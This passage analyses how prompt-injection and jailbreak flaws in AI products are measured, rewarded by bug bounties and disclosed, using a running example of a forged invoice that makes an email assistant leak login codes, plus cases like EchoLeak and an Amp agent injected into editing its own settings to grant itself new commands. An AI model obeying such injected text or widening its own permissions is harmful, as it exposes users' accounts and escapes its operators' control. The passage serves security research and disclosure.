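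Microsoft did not give the flaw in its Agent Framework a CVE number because the product was not yet generally available when Check Point reported the flaw. The CVE rules advise against assigning numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. That exception is narrower than Microsoft's, because companies often publish early versions for anyone to try before general availability.

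### Scoring an attack that works sometimes

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10, and NIST's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. They disagreed about whether the attack reached beyond the vulnerable component and whether it let the attacker alter anything. Both rated the attack's complexity as low. If they had rated it high, as they would for an attack that needs luck, Microsoft's score would have been 7.5 and NIST's 5.9. The complexity rating doesn't measure how often an attack works.

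OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has been developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to supplement CVSS. It also rates the agent, including how independently it acts, which tools it has and how unpredictable its behaviour is. Unpredictability raises the AIVSS score because it makes an agent harder to secure, even though CVSS gives a lower score to an attack that depends on luck, since such an attack is harder to use. Both adjustments are defensible, but neither is a substitute for measuring how often an attack succeeds.

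The AI Vulnerability Database, AVID (2026), does publish rates. In one entry from March 2026, an automated scanner tested whether instructions planted in long prompts could hijack gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model passed 253 of 256 tests. If the tests were independent, its true failure rate on prompts like these was probably between 0.2% and 3.4%.

The entry lists the model, its developer, the company that hosted it and the type of attack, so it holds information that a CVE record has no field for. The model's weights are published, so other researchers can repeat the test on the same model years later. But the 98.8% score comes from a static test and doesn't measure what damage a hijack would do.

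### Comparing rates before and after a repair

When a repair changes only the model's behaviour, a developer has to verify it by measuring. Suppose the false invoice succeeded in 16 of 200 attempts on the June version of the email assistant. The developer retrains the model, and the same message then succeeds in four of 200 attempts. The success rate has fallen from 8% to 2%, but some of the difference could be luck. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after the repair, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of attempts, an approximate 95% range for the true fall is:

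p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The attack's success rate fell by 6 ± 4.2 percentage points, so the true fall is probably between about 2 and 10 points. The repair seems to have helped, although the attack still works sometimes.

That calculation treats all the attempts as independent. With four attempts on each of 50 mailboxes and a correlation of 0.5 between attempts on the same mailbox, 200 attempts give as much information as 80 independent ones, and the range widens to 6 ± 6.7 points. The data would then be compatible with no improvement. Adding mailboxes would narrow the range more than repeating the message on the same ones.

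Smaller improvements take larger tests to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 8% to 4%, the tester needs about 550 independent attempts on each version. It is also best to alternate between the two versions during the same week, because a new spam filter or an unannounced update could otherwise cause a fall that the developer credits to the retraining.

This comparison covers only one message, so the tester should also prepare a set of rewordings that the developer doesn't see and measure their success rate on both versions. If the original message stops working but the rewordings succeed as often as before, the developer has blocked only that message.

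## What do bug bounties pay for, and how often must an attack work?

A developer can measure a repair this way only after somebody has reported the attack. Bug bounties pay outsiders to report attacks, and their rules affect which attacks outsiders look for. Suppose a researcher has used the false invoice to get a login code out of test mailboxes in 16 of 200 attempts and wants to be paid for the finding.

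### Harm to someone else

Most programmes pay only for attacks that can harm someone other than the attacker. Under its 2023 criteria, Google accepted injections that change a victim's account without the victim noticing, and rejected jailbreaks that researchers carry out in their own sessions. As of November 2024, Microsoft didn't normally pay for injections in its Copilot assistant that affect only the attacker or produce text that only the attacker sees. Mozilla's 0DIN pays for flaws in other companies' AI products. Under its *Program Scope*, an attack on an application has to read, change or run something without authorisation. 0DIN treats attacks that affect only what the model writes as jailbreaks and handles them separately.

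The reasoning comes from ordinary software. A web shop customer who finds an odd way to display their own order gains nothing, but one who can display everybody's orders has crossed a boundary. Likewise, someone who tricks their own email assistant into reading out their own mail gains nothing, whereas the false invoice gives a stranger access to the victim's mail.

A further reason Google excludes jailbreaks is that it considers a bounty the wrong format for problems with content. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the AI programme Google launched in October 2025 excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues on these grounds. Google asks people to report them through the product instead, and to include the model and the context. That makes sense if the remedy is more training, since a developer needs many examples and a single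 well-paid report supplies only one.

Google pays for attacks that change a victim's data or leak sensitive information without the user's approval. A prompt injection can do either, so an exclusion of "prompt injections" does not necessarily rule out the false invoice. The researcher should follow Thacker's advice and report that the assistant sends login codes to outside addresses, using the invoice as the demonstration.

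The victim can be the company itself rather than another user. The customer who keeps asking the airline's agent for a refund acts only in their own session, but the airline loses money. OpenAI pays for flaws that expose its confidential information, including information about how its models reason, and Google pays for attacks that steal a model.

A flaw also doesn't have to be fully fixable to earn a bounty, which matters for Bargury's argument. A March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguishes a vulnerability, which requires a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often inherent in a useful feature. Google doesn't expect to switch off such a feature, but it pays for reports that help it limit exploitation at scale. An email assistant's ability to send messages fits that description well. OpenAI is stricter about flaws outside its listed categories, for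 which it wants "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

### What researchers must show, and what they earn

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for problems that can cause real harm but don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. An injection qualifies if it hijacks a victim's agent at least 50% of the time and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The top payment is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and a report must also recommend steps to deal with the problem. Google's top payment is $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

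| Programme | Pays for | Leaves out | Evidence | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's own information, ways around account controls | Jailbreaks | Injections must work at least 50% of the time | Up to $7,500 |
| Google AI programme, October 2025 | Changes to a victim's data, leaks, model theft | Jailbreaks, alignment issues, injections as such | Reporter has verified the flaw and shows a clear threat | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
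| Microsoft Copilot, November 2024 | Serious flaws that affect customers | Attacks that affect only the attacker, offensive or false answers | Steps that reproduce the flaw on the latest version | $4,000 to $30,000 |
| Mozilla 0DIN, April 2026 | Unauthorised reading, writing or execution through an app | Changes to the model's output alone (handled separately) | An unauthorised action through the app | Reading $1,000 to $5,000, writing $2,500 to $7,500, execution $5,000 to $15,000 |

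The false invoice works 8% of the time, so it would not qualify at OpenAI. It could qualify at Microsoft, but an engineer who followed the steps once would have a 92% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

The quality of a report can affect the payment as much as the severity of the flaw. Microsoft pays $30,000 for an excellent report on a critical flaw and $12,000 for a poor one. It also pays $12,000 for an excellent report on a flaw one level less severe.

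The category can matter even more, because OpenAI has a separate bounty for security vulnerabilities, and its staff may move a report from one programme to the other. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised its security payments that November. It now pays a base of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, or $172,000 with bonuses. A researcher whose hijack counts as a security vulnerability could therefore earn many times the $7,500 that the safety programme offered in March.

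0DIN's categories overlap in a similar way. An injection that makes an agent read a login code from a mailbox is a read violation. If the agent leaks the code by contacting the attacker's server, the attack also seems to fit 0DIN's definition of an execute violation, for which the maximum bounty is three times as high.

### When companies do pay for jailbreaks

A jailbreak that yields instructions for a biological weapon happens in the attacker's own session but endangers other people. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore run separate bounties for universal jailbreaks. In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for one that got past Claude's filters for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

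OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened to applicants on 23 April. Participants, whom OpenAI vets, look for a single prompt that makes GPT-5.5 answer all five questions in a set about biological safety. The prompt must work from an empty chat without triggering OpenAI's moderation. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial success. The bounty covers only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A confidentiality agreement covers every prompt, answer and finding.

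The five-question test has no stated success rate, but chance still affects the result. If a prompt works on each question 80% of the time, independently, it would work on all five in one pass only about 33% of the time. A participant who could make six passes would have about a 91% chance of at least one perfect score, so the difficulty depends heavily on how many passes OpenAI allows.

### The case for a 50% threshold

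An engineer has to reproduce a reported attack before fixing the flaw. If the attack works half the time, five attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. The false invoice works 8% of the time, so five attempts would have only a 34% chance, and the engineer would need 36 attempts to have a 95% chance.

The threshold also reduces the number of attempts needed to check a repair. An attack that still works half the time has only a 3% chance of failing five times in a row.

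Companies also need to limit weak reports. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a guide to designing these programmes, warns that a new AI bounty attracts transcripts from everyone who has ever made a model ignore its system prompt. Reports of stolen data can get buried if they arrive in the same queue as reports of rude answers. Microsoft excludes false successes in which the model only appears to run code or makes up a leaked system prompt. Such a fabrication can happen once by chance, but one that happens consistently would still pass a 50% test.

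The threshold may encourage researchers to do more work before they report. According to Pogorelec, OpenAI says that a reliable demonstration isolates the bug, shows when an attacker can exploit it and makes the impact clear. The researchers who attacked OpenSSH learned a great deal about the flaw by improving their odds. But users remain exposed while researchers improve an attack, and a criminal who finds the 8% version can improve it too.

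### What the threshold misses

The damage an attack does depends on more than its success rate. On average:

expected harm = success rate × number of targets × harm per success

If an attacker sends the false invoice to 10,000 users of the assistant and it works on 8% of them, 800 lose their login codes. An attack that works 60% of the time but requires private knowledge of one particular user produces 0.6 victims on average. Only the second attack would meet OpenAI's threshold. When the harm per victim is the same, an 8% attack does more damage than a 60% attack if it reaches more than 7.5 times as many people.

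tianpan.co makes this argument with a more dramatic example. If an agent makes a million tool calls a day, an 8% attack that sends money would supposedly cause 80,000 unauthorised transfers a day. That would be true only if the attacker's text reached every one of the million calls. If it reached one call in 10,000, there would be eight transfers a day. Eight thefts a day is still a serious problem, and the attack behind them would still fall short of 50%.

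The best argument for the threshold is the effort that triage takes, but software may be weakening it. OpenAI's engineers already use the company's models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes, according to Pogorelec. If a program can send the invoice to 200 test mailboxes overnight and check whether each code leaked, a success rate of 8% is hardly more trouble to confirm than one of 50%. Engineers would still have to deal with worthless reports, but a low success rate is a poor way to identify them.

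### What ten runs can show

OpenAI's announcement gives the 50% figure without a number of attempts, and the number makes a large difference. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each of n independent runs, the chance of exactly s successes is:

C(n, s) × pˢ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ

C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose which s of the n runs succeed. The probability that the attack passes the test is the sum of the chances for every s that is at least half of n.

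| True success rate | Chance of passing with 10 runs | Chance of passing with 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.06% | Practically none |
| 30% | 15% | Practically none |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |

If an attack must succeed in at least five of ten runs, one that works only 30% of the time passes 15% of the time. An attack that works exactly half the time meets OpenAI's requirement but fails the test 38% of the time. A hundred runs distinguish a 40% success rate from a 60% one quite well, but no number of runs can reliably classify an attack right at the threshold.

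Researchers can also improve their chances without improving the attack. If an attack works 30% of the time, a researcher who runs five batches of ten and submits the best one has about a 56% chance of passing. They may do this without intending to cheat, since it's natural to assume that a batch where little worked was set up wrongly. A programme can prevent this by asking for every run, including the failed ones, or by doing the runs itself.

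These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If all ten runs use the same mailbox and its messages happen to help the attack, the researcher may see ten successes even though the attack would fail against most other users.

### A better report for an unreliable attack

tianpan.co suggests replacing the yes-or-no question with a measured rate. The researcher would submit the payload, the model version and configuration, the number of successes in at least 20 attempts, and a full record of one success. A claim of 12 successes in 50 attempts is something an engineer can confirm or refute.

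Twenty attempts are too few for rarer attacks. The false invoice would fail all 20 about 19% of the time, and even when it worked, the count would usually be only one, two or three. A report should therefore give an interval that shows how uncertain the rate is. Wilson's method works reasonably well for small counts. With s successes in n independent attempts, the 95% interval is approximately:

(s + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(s(n − s)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

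Twelve successes in 50 attempts give an observed rate of 24%, with an interval of 14% to 37%. Five successes in ten attempts give an interval of 24% to 76%, so an attack that just passes OpenAI's test could have a true success rate of only one in four.

For the false invoice, 16 successes in 200 independent attempts would give an interval of 5% to 13% for the success rate. But the researcher made four attempts on each of 50 mailboxes. With a correlation of 0.5 between attempts on the same mailbox, the interval widens to about 4% to 16%. Even a 4% success rate would mean about 400 victims among 10,000 recipients.

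The report should also give the date and settings of the test, and say what the victim loses each time the attack succeeds, which here is one login code and possibly the account it unlocks. Finally, it should tell the company what an attacker needs. For the false invoice, that is only the victim's email address and a login page that sends codes by email, so the number of possible targets is very large.

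With this information, a company could base payments on expected harm. tianpan.co recommends paying in proportion to the success rate. This is better than a cut-off, but it doesn't account for how many people an attacker can reach.

Programme rules can make it harder to measure how often an attack works. Microsoft forbids phishing other people, accessing anyone else's data, and automated testing that generates significant traffic. These rules are reasonable, but they require researchers to play the victim in test accounts, and 200 runs might count as significant traffic. A company that wants good estimates could offer a test environment and state how many runs it allows.

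### When are two reports the same bug?

Some bounty hunters complain that companies close reports of different bugs as duplicates because each one involves "prompt injection". This matters because Microsoft pays only the first person to report an issue, although a later reporter who adds something new may get the difference between the payments. Google doesn't pay for issues it already knows about.

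Suppose three researchers each report a different one of Thacker's three email bugs. A company that files them all under "prompt injection" would pay for one report and close the other two, although each bug needs its own fix. The CVE Program assigns separate numbers to flaws that developers can fix independently, and that rule would be a good test for bounties too.

The test is harder to apply when the repair is more training, because nobody knows beforehand which other attacks the training will stop. The company could keep the later report open, replay its payload after the repair, and pay if the payload still worked about as often as before. Researchers would wait longer for their money, but the company would base its decision on evidence about the attack rather than on the attack's label.

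Microsoft also excludes kinds of vulnerability for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". A broad reading of this rule could exclude every new report of prompt injection, because vendors expect to work on mitigations for it indefinitely. The rule is sensible for problems that will be fixed within a month.

tianpan.co would pay five to ten times as much for a new kind of attack as for a known one, while still paying something for rediscoveries. This fits what Gray Swan's competitions found, since wordings were plentiful and the strategies behind them recurred. A bounty that pays the same for each wording rewards people for producing the things that are easiest to find and least useful to block.

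### What have bounties produced?

HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for others, reported rapid growth in 2025. According to tianpan.co's account of the figures, valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose by 210%, prompt injection findings by 540%, and the number of programmes that accept AI flaws by 270%. The increases don't show that AI products became less secure, because more programmes were accepting AI flaws. If the figures cover the same period, there were 3.7 times as many of these programmes and 3.1 times as many AI reports, so the average programme received about 16% fewer reports, although its injection findings rose by about 73%.

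According to SecurityWeek, Google had paid researchers more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products by October 2025, and it paid $12 million across all its bounties in 2024 alone. AI flaws were therefore a small part of its bounty spending. The AI total doesn't show how many of the flaws Google fixed, or how well.

Outsiders often can't check that either. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies paid for injection flaws in agents without publishing advisories or CVE numbers. Microsoft paid Bargury's team $8,000 for its attack on Copilot Studio, which shows that it took the report seriously, but not whether it closed a route for stolen data or only blocked one text.

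Some reports lead to no repair. According to a guide on tianpan.co, the most damaging failure a programme can have is for the AI team to close each finding as "expected probabilistic behavior", because researchers stop submitting after about three such replies. The guide's remedy is a deadline for limiting the harm by adding a filter or removing a permission, without waiting for the next round of training.

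Bounties for jailbreaks are even harder to judge from outside. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, outside testers spent about 1,000 hours looking for jailbreaks. Within days of the release, people were arguing over whether someone had found one. The total number of hours means little unless we know how the testers divided them. If a jailbreak takes an expert seven hours to find, 25 people who each work for 40 hours are much more likely to find it than 1,000 people who each try for an hour.

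Disputes like the one over Fable 5 can also arise when the two sides mean different things by "jailbreak". One forbidden answer shows that a safeguard failed once, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties pay for a method that works across a whole set of questions. Fable 5 also passes some requests to an older model, so anyone who claims to have broken it needs to show which model answered. Testing on a fixed set of questions, like the five in OpenAI's biology bounty, would settle much of the argument if outsiders could see the results.

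### From reports to competitions

A bounty programme receives reports of successful attacks but usually no record of the failed ones. If the number of reports doubles, the product may have become weaker, or twice as many people may have looked. Competitions avoid this problem because the organisers record every attempt. They also fix the model version and judge success the same way for everyone, so participants don't have to persuade an engineer that an attack is real.

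Huntr, a bounty platform for AI flaws, announces in *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* that it is switching from written reports to challenges. It complains of long reports with exhaustive steps and months of waiting for a company to assess them. Huntr has an interest in promoting its new format, but it handled such reports and is in a good position to know how slow the process was.

Competitions can also be cheap. The prizes in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest came to less than $3 per successful attempt, although many of those attempts were near-copies, so each distinct discovery cost much more. The results of the second competition went straight to people who could use them, because staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes co-wrote the paper by Dziemian and colleagues.

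In October 2026, Gray Swan launched its largest competition so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, and that Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November. Reflection, which develops models that anyone can download, entered its own model, Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the contest as a three-week bounty on "production agent harnesses", the software companies actually use to run their models as agents.

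Testing the real software makes the contest more like an ordinary bounty, because an attack must also get past the safeguards around the model. But for safety, the agents still work in simulated environments, so a participant might miss a weakness like the Microsoft Teams address that let EchoLeak send data out, unless the organisers had copied it. Competitions are better for comparing products and measuring how often attacks work, while a bounty on the live product can find weaknesses that nobody thought to include in a test.

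Sharing the cost makes sense because an attack that beats one sponsor's agent may also beat another's, and each sponsor would otherwise have to pay someone to rediscover it. A sponsor also learns about attacks that first worked on a competitor's model, before anyone tries them on its own model.

A shortage of attackers may limit bug bounties more than a shortage of money. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models. When the company's first contest opened in September 2024, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Setting up an attack on an agent now takes much more technical skill, partly because agents are complex and not because defences have improved. Gray Swan also sells security testing, so it benefits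 if people think good attackers are scarce. The company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates, and Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could still become fairly competent without years of experience.

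## Who should be told about a flaw, and when?

Someone who has hijacked the email assistant with the false invoice has to decide whom to tell, even if no bounty programme will pay for the report. Telling only the assistant's developer gives the developer time to act before attackers learn of the weakness. Telling rival developers may protect their users too. Telling the public lets users take precautions but also informs attackers.

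### What secrecy buys

Under the usual arrangement for ordinary software, the vendor gets enough time to deal with a flaw before the public hears of it, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024). The agreed period of silence is called an embargo. In August 2026, for example, the security company Wiz found flaws in PHP, the language behind WordPress and many other web programs, that let an attacker run code on a site without logging in. According to the schedule Willison reproduces, Wiz told PHP's developers on 24 August, they began work on a fix on 21 September, and the patch and the announcement came out together on 21 October, 58 days after the report.

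An embargo helps only if few other people find the flaw in the meantime, and AI tools make that less likely. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* cites a worker who sorts incoming reports and sees waves of nearly identical ones within days of an AI-assisted discovery. Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its fix. According to Willison (2026), the open-source developer Anil Madhavapeddy saw automated probes for a flaw reach a website about ten minutes after a fix became public. On an open-source security mailing list, Jeremy Stanley therefore advises colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they are necessary. But Stanley (2026) also passes on the objection that public AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could use one to find the same flaw is like saying that anyone could find any flaw with enough time and money.

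These examples concern software that people install. The operator of a hosted email assistant publishes no patch for attackers to study, so a short period of secrecy works better for a hosted assistant than for installed software.

The lack of a complete fix is a more serious problem, because an embargo that lasts until the flaw is gone might never end. But a partial fix can justify a delay. Suppose that once the false invoice is public, copycats send it to 50,000 users before they lose interest. At a success rate of 8%, 4,000 users lose a login code. If publication waits five days while the developer cuts the rate to 1%, only 500 do. Waiting another 85 days would save nobody else if the rate stayed at 1%, and would leave users unwarned about any attacker who had found the trick independently.

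The calculation assumes that the repair also works against copycats who adapt the attack. If they can reword the invoice in an afternoon and get back to 8%, the five days protect nobody, and Bargury's objection to private reporting holds. The case for a delay therefore depends on how well the repair generalises, and the length of the delay should depend on how long a useful repair takes. The customary 90 days is far too long for a change that an operator can make overnight.

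Some companies fix flaws quickly. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found two new flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and combined them with agent hijacking in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. Part of that attack used conventional security flaws, which are easier to repair than a model's behaviour.

Fast, invisible updates can also leave a researcher unable to show that a flaw existed. Cattell and colleagues point out that nobody can reproduce a problem in a hosted model after the developer has fixed it. The developer could quietly fix the flaw and then dispute that it ever existed. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of failures in systems built on language models, keeps full transcripts in a restricted archive and proposes giving reviewers and affected companies a cryptographic commitment, which acts as a fingerprint of the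 archive. Anyone who later receives the archive can use the fingerprint to check that nobody has altered it since. The fingerprint can't prove that the original transcripts were genuine, so it helps to have a second person witness the attack before the researcher reports it.

### One developer, every developer or everyone

Reporting a flaw privately to one developer makes the most sense when the flaw is in that developer's own code. EchoLeak relied on a Microsoft Teams address that Microsoft had approved, so Microsoft had to fix it and its rivals had little to do. Keeping a flaw private can also give the developer more than one attempt at a fix. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) describes an injection in a GitHub issue that made Claude Code run an attacker's commands and leak credentials. Anthropic issued several patches during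 the disclosure process before it assigned a CVE number.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who work at AI safety organisations, extend the case for private reports to jailbreaks. They argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. This is compatible with Bargury's position if "fix" means blocking the reported technique.

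When a flaw is reported privately, nobody outside can tell whether the developer did anything about it. Shayne Longpre, the lead researcher on FLARE-AI, complains in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that people either email flaws privately to a developer, where the reports disappear, or broadcast them on social media, and that neither reliably gets the flaws fixed. Some private reports are also shared beyond the developer. Mozilla's bounty programme sells customers access, hundreds of days early, to the same reports that vendors use for repairs. Its *Public Disclosures* page lists 92 public reports and 796 hidden ones. Early access helps customers protect their own systems, but it also increases the number of people who could leak an attack.

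Reporting an attack to one company does little good if the attack works on eight companies' models, as the Inception jailbreak did. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) therefore calls universal jailbreaks coordination problems rather than single-vendor bugs.

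Telling every affected developer also helps when one of them already has a defence, because the others can copy it. In 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models against dangerous misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Every weakness they found belonged to a known class of attack that already has a defence, so the developers with weaker safeguards could have copied much of what they needed. These tests covered jailbreaks, though, and no developer has a comparably good defence against injections that others could copy.

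Coordination also has drawbacks. If each of eight companies has a 5% chance of leaking an attack during an embargo, the chance that at least one leaks it is 34%. The companies may also disagree about whether there is a flaw. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) covers systems that agents use to make payments. The researchers told three organisations on 6 July 2026 and set a 90-day embargo. Google's programme for open-source software declined the reports about Google's payment protocol, and the other two organisations hadn't responded when the first version of the paper appeared. That version left out working attacks and the exact location of each flaw. Because the embargo had a fixed end date of 4 October, no organisation could delay publication of those details indefinitely by ignoring the report.

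The case for immediate publication is strongest when attackers already know the method and users can protect themselves. Bargury's comparison with malware relies on both conditions. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how models' safeguards weaken over long conversations, applies a similar rule to jailbreaks that present a request as academic work or a simulation. Its author told no vendor beforehand, because the technique was already in the literature, but withheld the exact prompts, which other researchers can request.

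That choice shows that researchers can publish a finding without publishing the payload. Users of the email assistant need to know that a stranger's message can make it forward login codes, and that switching off the send tool prevents this. They don't need the wording of the invoice, though developers may need it, at least until they have tested their fix.

Publishing a flaw after it is repaired also helps developers whom nobody thought to contact. In August 2025, Johann Rehberger published a long series of flaws in coding agents, which Willison lists in *The Summer of Johann*. In Cursor, diagrams could contain image addresses that sent data out unseen, much as in EchoLeak. In Amp, an injection could make the agent edit its own settings to allow itself new commands. Anyone building a similar agent could check for both mistakes without waiting for a private report.

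### What 264 companies accept

Researchers can report a flaw privately only if there is somewhere to send the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make products with substantial AI capabilities, using lists from the market analysts Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36%). Of the 264, 40% ran bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave only a contact address or something similar. Among companies that make models, only 8% had no channel.

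Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Piao and colleagues report that prompt injection was in scope in 71% of the policies that took a position on it, and jailbreaking in 27% of the policies that took a position on jailbreaking. Neither percentage is out of all 48 companies, and the table gives the counts.

| Type of flaw | Policies that include it | Policies that exclude it | Share that include it |
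|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The ten policies that expressly accept prompt injection belong to fewer than 4% of the companies in the study, but other companies may still accept such reports. Cursor's policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities, yet the company has patched an injection that let attackers run code. Only seven companies with a reporting channel explicitly rejected all AI reports. Companies are most open to reports when their policies describe the damage rather than the method, which supports Thacker's advice to report "Unauthorized Email Sending" rather than "prompt injection".

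The reasons for exclusions bear on the futility argument. Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the behaviour was to be expected. Five said such problems can't be reproduced reliably, and two, including OpenAI, said they can't be patched or fixed directly. Some companies therefore object to randomness or the lack of a fix, but more object that a report shows no harm, which a researcher can answer with a better demonstration.

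Policies have generally followed attacks. Researchers published the first academic model extraction attack in 2016, but no company put such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection. Asana, which makes project management software, added prompt injection to its policy in 2020, before most people had heard of it. Piao and colleagues warn that companies may have handled AI flaws under general rules before they wrote specific ones, so the delay in practice may have been shorter than the delay in the documents.

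The study's data end in August 2025, and some of its classifications are out of date. It lists OpenAI among the companies that sent AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel, but OpenAI has since opened its Safety Bug Bounty. Governments are also encouraging such programmes. Professional Security reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have published principles for bounty and disclosure programmes that cover "safeguard bypasses".

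If the email assistant runs on another company's model, the assistant's developer can remove the send tool but can't retrain the model, and the researcher may not know which model it is. Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or say which AI services they use, so that researchers can contact the right company themselves.

### One report for many recipients

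Sven Cattell, whose criticism of red teaming appeared in the *Hackers' Almanack*, had already proposed a disclosure system for AI with Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee in 2024. They started from the fact that everyone expects machine-learning models to make mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is nearly useless, and even thousands of missed emails may call only for more training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter. Some failures, however, are so serious that a developer can't tolerate even one.

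Somebody therefore has to decide when a mistake counts as a flaw. Cattell and colleagues judge mistakes against the developer's own model card, which can expand later to cover common uses that the developer didn't foresee. Software checks reports where it can, and an independent panel settles disputes. Without the panel, a developer could reject a valid report by claiming that the model was within its normal error rate, and a reporter could present a few unlucky outputs as a pattern. The 2024 exercise at DEF CON tested this system, including the panel.

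In 2025, Longpre and other researchers addressed attacks that work on several companies' models. They proposed standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers and a Disclosure Coordination Center. Bugcrowd says the centre would send each report to everyone affected and manage the timing of publication. Bugcrowd runs bounty programmes, so it has a commercial interest in more reporting, but such centres already exist for ordinary software. CERT/CC did similar work when it published the note on Inception.

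FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of this system. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The systems' forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Recipients said they need to know whether a reporter has published the flaw or is about to, since that affects how urgently they must act. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms had a question about this.

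A person who reports the false invoice through FLARE-AI would go through these steps:

1. The form asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Even possessing such material can be illegal, so the form directs those cases to the proper authorities.
2. The answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30.
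3. The system produces a report that both people and software can read, and suggests recipients based on the affected product.
4. The reporter either downloads the report and handles it alone, or selects recipients from dozens of developers, government agencies and databases, and the system sends it to all of them.

The system doesn't store reports centrally by default, which avoids creating a single collection of unrepaired flaws for attackers to steal. But sending a report to dozens of recipients creates the risk of leaks described earlier, and recipients can still ignore it. Researchers tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to changes in the form. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

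### What to share after a competition

Gray Swan and its partners had to decide what to do with thousands of successful attacks after their second competition. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI received the full set. The public got the test environment and 95 attacks on Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model. Those 95 are about 3.5% of the organisers' benchmark. Other researchers can ask the organisers to run the rest against a model.

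This arrangement keeps most working attacks away from criminals while letting each lab train against the attacks that beat its own models. Its weakness is that a lab may not receive some of the most useful attacks because they beat a rival's closed model. Attacks that succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on the other models too, but another lab would receive one only if a participant had also used it against that lab's model or an open-weight one. The two government institutes could see the pattern across all the models, but they don't train them.

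The 95 published attacks can also do harm. They worked on Qwen, and people who run a downloaded copy don't get a quick fix when its developer learns of an attack. The rule therefore favours customers of closed models over users of open ones. But an attacker can download Qwen and search for attacks without limits or monitoring, so secrecy would have protected its users less than it protects customers of closed models.

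### Friendly Fire

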